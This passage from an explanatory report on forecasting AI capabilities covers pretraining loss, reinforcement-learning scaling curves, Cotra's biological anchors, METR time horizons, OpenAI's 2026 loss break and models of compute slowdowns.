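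Ivanov also measured how much pretraining loss leaves unexplained in the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models, which had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval: 35–75%). The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, so it is less likely that using code was misleading. But release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, including RL, fine-tuning data and longer reasoning, so the analysis can't show which of them raised the scores. The result may also not apply to closed frontier models.

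The arrival of large-scale RL may have been impossible to predict from any loss curve. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that each company's scores sped up because it had started using RL for reasoning at large scale. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but those were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

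### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

RL compute grew very quickly from a small base. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*). OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1, though OpenAI may have changed other things too.

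Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for RL. They measured the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 50,000, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million.

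The curve predicted well within a single run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters and extended it to 100,000, and the real results stayed close. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. These extrapolations were by a factor of two or three, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. The test problems also came from the same mathematics collection as the training data, although scores on a separate competition exam improved in a similar way.

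The ceiling is harder to predict because it depends on the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased. A lab can therefore forecast the rest of a run it has started, but it can't use the curve to predict what the next improvement in method will bring. The different ceilings also lend some support to Forethought's suspicion that RL depends on scale, because once the better recipe passes the weaker one's ceiling, no amount of compute would let the weaker one catch up.

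Scaling predictions get worse outside the subject a model trains on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The team also fitted curves to the early part of training and extended them to twice the compute. These forecasts worked well for mathematics and average scores, but less well for coding and planning.

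Letting a model attempt each problem many times before RL is one way to anticipate what RL will bring out. If RL mostly makes a model use its existing good strategies more often, rare successes before training should become common afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this. The Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after RL, compared with 3.24 before. In mathematics, RL typically raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. However, 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or just rare.

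### Longer reasoning at the time of use

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam for high school students. Each tenfold increase in inference compute added about the same number of points. Ord counts this as another case of very poor returns, since steady gains require compute to grow exponentially. These gains must shrink before accuracy reaches 100%, and the gain on one exam is a poor guide to the gain on a different kind of task.

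Making repeated attempts is a simpler way to use inference compute. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Cheng and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model solved BoxNet puzzles in 3.8% of attempts. Given 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it solved only 34% of them, because it almost never succeeded on most of the puzzles. If they had all been equally hard for it, it would have solved 98% within 100 attempts. RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. An average success rate is a poor guide to what more attempts will achieve. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but much harder for legal advice.

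Snell, Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). With the same total compute, extra reasoning sometimes let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but mainly on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was a better use of compute.

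Models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and nobody has published a law for that. This difference may explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026 while the ECI rose no faster than before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note from 5 December in which METR suggests that benchmark scores depend on both the strength of the pretrained model and how well it uses extra tokens. OpenAI's models improved mostly in the first at some times and mostly in the second at others. METR calls this only a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If this explanation is right, a forecaster needs to predict both the model's strength and its use of extra tokens. Written reasoning does not lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news's report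 on OpenAI's post.

### From scores to usefulness

Even an accurate forecast of a model's average score leaves much uncertainty about particular skills. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model's overall capability explains about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a test of real programming problems and worse on one that involves interpreting images, while Google's did the reverse. The companies had probably focused on different skills, and a forecaster can't predict a lab's focus from its compute budget.

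The error grows again when forecasts go from scores to useful work. The ten best models in that study were within about 0.2 of each other on its capability scale, and a forecast error of that size changes the predicted time horizon by a factor of two. Most jobs are also less tidy than a benchmark. A model that completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, unless it notices its errors and corrects them. Whether an employer would accept that depends on how much a mistake costs and how easily someone can catch it.

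GPT-4.5 illustrates how poorly loss can track usefulness. *GPT 4.5* quotes a developer who was confident that labs can predict test loss but could say only that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than GPT-4o. But less than seven weeks after releasing it in February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers, because the newer GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

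## How far compute trends can forecast capabilities

Forecasters like compute because it grows more steadily than any other input to AI. To make a forecast from it, they project how much compute the largest training runs will use, convert that into a level of capability, and find when the projection reaches the level in question. Methods also improve, so most forecasters use effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute.

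### How errors change the date

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an ability would require 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, or 200 times as much. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and reaches the target in about two years. The table shows how the wait changes with other plausible growth rates, and with a target a hundred times higher.

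| Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Years until 10^29 FLOP | Years until 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 5× | 1.5× | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 4.0 | 7.5 |

Compute could fall short of projections if money runs short or if the largest run can't keep taking a bigger share of the world's chips. The gain from better methods is uncertain even for the past, with estimates ranging from about 1.5× a year in small runs to 3× or more. Predicting which abilities these gains will produce is the weakest step, because nobody knows how much compute an ability takes until a model has it.

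Fast growth makes these mistakes matter less than they seem to. Underestimating the requirement a hundredfold moves the date by less than two years in the first row but by three and a half years in the last, so compute-based forecasts get less reliable when growth slows.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. No such system existed to measure, so she used biology to estimate the compute needed to train one.

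Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At about 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Another anchor started from the size of the human genome. For the remaining three, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how much training it would need, depending on whether it had to act for seconds or for years before getting feedback on its performance.

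Cotra weighted the anchors, projected how much compute people would be able to afford, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to around 2040. Her assumptions about the inputs can now be compared with what happened.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years, or 1.32× a year | 1.35× a year |
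| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion to $1 billion for Grok 4 |
| Gain from methods | Doubles every 2 to 3 years, or 1.26× to 1.41× a year | 1.5× to 3× a year |

The cost of Grok 4 is a rough estimate based on 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 40% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Even so, Cotra's forecasts were close for hardware and spending, but too low for methods.

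Eliezer Yudkowsky objected mainly to the conversion, arguing in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that in 1988 Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. He also argued that the compute AI needs depends on what its builders know, so one unforeseen idea could make the estimate irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly to put bounds on the date, not to find the most likely one.

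The anchors are too far apart to narrow the forecast much. Effective compute would take more than 14 years to grow from the lowest to the highest at 15× a year, and 30 years at 3.75× a year. GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor in 2023 without transforming the economy, though Cotra had already adjusted that anchor upwards. Grok 4's training run was equivalent to 4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods if methods improved 1.5× a year, or 10^29 FLOP if they improved 3×. Both figures are far below most of her anchors, yet by 2026 models not much larger were producing new mathematics and doing a good deal of AI research.

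That history supports Yudkowsky's doubts about the conversion, but it doesn't show that compute is useless for forecasting. Cotra's projections of hardware and spending held up, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, was still the main design. The largest changes since 2020, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, took a lot of compute as well as new ideas. Cotra's median forecast of 2050 for transformative AI now looks late, but nobody can score it properly until transformative AI arrives or clearly fails to.

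### Time horizons

A forecaster can skip the conversion from compute to capability by plotting capability directly against the date, as METR does with its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long those who succeed take. It then fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

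GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of any two-hour job. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

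From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024, or nearly 11× a year. Starting from a horizon of five hours, a year of growth would bring it to 16 hours at the slower rate and 54 at the faster one.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the two rates. The best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend continued. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much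 too conservative.

By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy, so forecasters lost much of their ability to check the trend just as it seemed to be speeding up. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, also reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

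The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, that would move every forecast date by about eight months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which would also affect the growth rate.

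Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same gain in capability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On this curve, the difficulty of a task for an AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. So going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes and GPT-4.5 one of just over half an hour, so some of the rapid growth in that period may come from how closely the tasks in that range are spaced in difficulty. This can't explain the growth beyond 30 minutes, where each doubling was harder.

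A more practical objection is that horizons on benchmarks are much longer than horizons at work. Some forecasters estimate the newest models' horizons from ECI scores because there are no reliable direct measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons projected in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, were too high by factors of more than 110.

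A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even if both horizons grew at the same rate, AI would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's own work three years later than on the benchmark if the horizons doubled every seven months, or a year and a half later if they doubled every three and a half months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, which is a more serious problem for the trend. But staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

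### How a steady trend can hide a change of cause

The ECI has a different weakness as a forecasting tool. Its frontier rose in a nearly straight line both before and after reasoning models arrived, but the second line is steeper. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, while the frontier has gained 14 a year since September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 points in June 2024. Extending the old line from there would have given a forecast of about 142 points two years later, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

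The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% that October. There were probably too few models to date the change that precisely, but if the April date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

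In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It had not sped up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Labs had aimed much of their reinforcement learning at mathematics and programming, so the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

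Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, but several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. The choice makes little difference to a six-month forecast but an enormous difference to a five-year forecast.

Even the single line since 2024 combines the progress of different companies. OpenAI led at first, and Anthropic caught up after the later speedup that nostalgebraist noticed. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best model gained about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then about 21 a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic spent part of that period catching up with OpenAI, so the frontier as a whole did not double its speed a second time.

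A forecaster who extends such a line assumes that something will keep it rising, without having to say what. That worked from late 2024 to mid-2026, when reinforcement learning and longer reasoning replaced larger pretraining runs as the source of much of the progress. But each new source has its own limits, and a forecaster can't tell from the line when one is running out.

### The break of 2026

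OpenAI's loss figures are the clearest case of one measure changing trend while another did not. Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold speedup by fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. According to Techkoll, other reasonable fits give a speedup of between four and ten times.

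Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller. The faster fall means that OpenAI scaled up pretraining much faster than before, that its methods or data improved much faster, or that something is wrong with the measurements.

Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its measurements for a new way of splitting text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. That could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early part of the line too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the change.

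In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed pretraining, it could apply two years of ordinary improvements together and then use chips it already had for a series of larger runs. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, enough time for one of the three-to-four-month runs that outsiders assume, or for several overlapping ones. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

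A rough calculation suggests that catching up could have been enough. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.90 before the break to 0.732 for its best internal model in November. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about a third of the reducible loss under the DeepMind formula. The fall therefore required about 20 times as much effective compute if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, and nearly 100 times as much if it is 0.6.

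Two missed years of growth at 5× a year would provide a factor of 25. Two years of better methods at 1.5× to 3× a year would raise that to between 56 and 225. This only shows that the explanation is possible, because the floor is a guess and the formula comes from ordinary text rather than code. GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, also fits the explanation. OpenAI did complete one large pretraining run during the supposed gap, and part of the fall in loss in 2026 only returned it to a level it had already reached.

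On this account, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the faster rate in 2026. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, a third of the 2026 rate. If OpenAI has finished catching up, the fall should soon slow towards that average.

The other explanation is that AI was already speeding up the research. OpenAI's agents did far more work in 2026 than before, so they probably contributed something. But according to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining might come as soon as 2027. He probably wouldn't have written that if he thought AI had already caused one.

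Anthropic's figures fit the idea that OpenAI had more catching up to do, since Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. After Kaplan published the figures, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their rates can't be compared directly. But if both did speed up, a problem specific to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

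The ECI and METR's capability index show no break at that time. On Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose 6.3 points from early February to the end of July 2026, or about 13 a year, almost exactly the earlier rate. METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra tokens could explain the difference. Before 2026, OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at using extra tokens, which raised their scores without changing the loss. If they later improved mainly in pretraining, the loss would fall quickly while the scores rose at the usual pace.

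If METR is right, someone forecasting from the ECI alone would have missed a major change in how OpenAI was making progress, and someone forecasting from the loss alone would have expected benchmark scores to jump. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving models from before and after the break the same limited number of tokens. If it holds, the newer models should show a larger gain than they do on the ECI.

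### Progress that compute growth does not explain

A forecast based on compute assumes that the other inputs will keep growing as they did before. METR tested this assumption at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

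METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when it includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation. The public scores also fit nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

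Taken at face value, the result implies that AI was speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose compute and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute grows no faster, methods have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, and that research labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better ones. Labour then has to increase by the square of that speedup, a factor of four to nine. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she raises her guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff put the increase at about twelve, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

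Cotra says that if faster research keeps producing better AI researchers, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the findings count against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, that extra labour hardly helps. They don't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. They also can't show what would happen to methods that depend on scale if training runs stopped growing.

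### What slower growth in compute would do

The most detailed forecast of a slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that the growth of better methods depends on experiment compute. Once growth has settled down, this gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

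growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better methods, and E is experiment compute. All growth rates are logarithmic. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ how much experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the time horizon's growth rate.

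To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. The horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.454, and a single slope explained 95% of the variation once they corrected for how each model divided its compute between parameters and training text. The relationship levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

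The forecast then uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute keeps growing at about the usual rate until around 2028 and then slows. Models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off is real, one-week tasks would be reached seven years late instead of two.

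All this depends on the assumption that better methods come only from experiment compute. For example, if compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3.5× a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues infer, then with γ at 0.454 the time horizon doubles every 6.9 months, close to the long-run trend. The example starts from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

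| Compute growth | Do methods depend on compute? | Gain from methods | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | Either | 3.5× a year | 6.9 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 2× a year | No | 3.5× a year | 9.4 months | January 2029 | November 2031 |
| 2× a year | Yes | 1.9× a year | 13.8 months | June 2030 | August 2034 |
| None | No | 3.5× a year | 14.5 months | September 2030 | January 2035 |
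| None | Yes | None | No growth | Never | Never |

The two assumptions give identical forecasts as long as compute grows 4× a year, so it is hard to tell from past data which is right. If growth slows to 2× a year, the forecasts differ by a year and a half for one-month tasks and by almost three years for one-year tasks. If compute stops growing, one assumption gives a date of 2035, while under the other AI never reaches that level.

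The truth probably lies between the two. When Whitfill and colleagues let human researchers contribute in their model as well, halving compute growth cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumed OpenAI's staff grew 1.6× a year and didn't include AI agents. If METR is right that AI assistance sped up Anthropic's progress without faster growth in training compute, the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model had already failed at Anthropic by 2026. But agents run on chips, so a freeze would also limit how many a lab could use.

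The forecast also depends on the starting speed. If the horizon was doubling every three and a half months in early 2026, it would reach one-month tasks around March 2027 without a slowdown. Halving all growth from February 2026 would delay that only to around April 2028, the same date as in the first row of the table.
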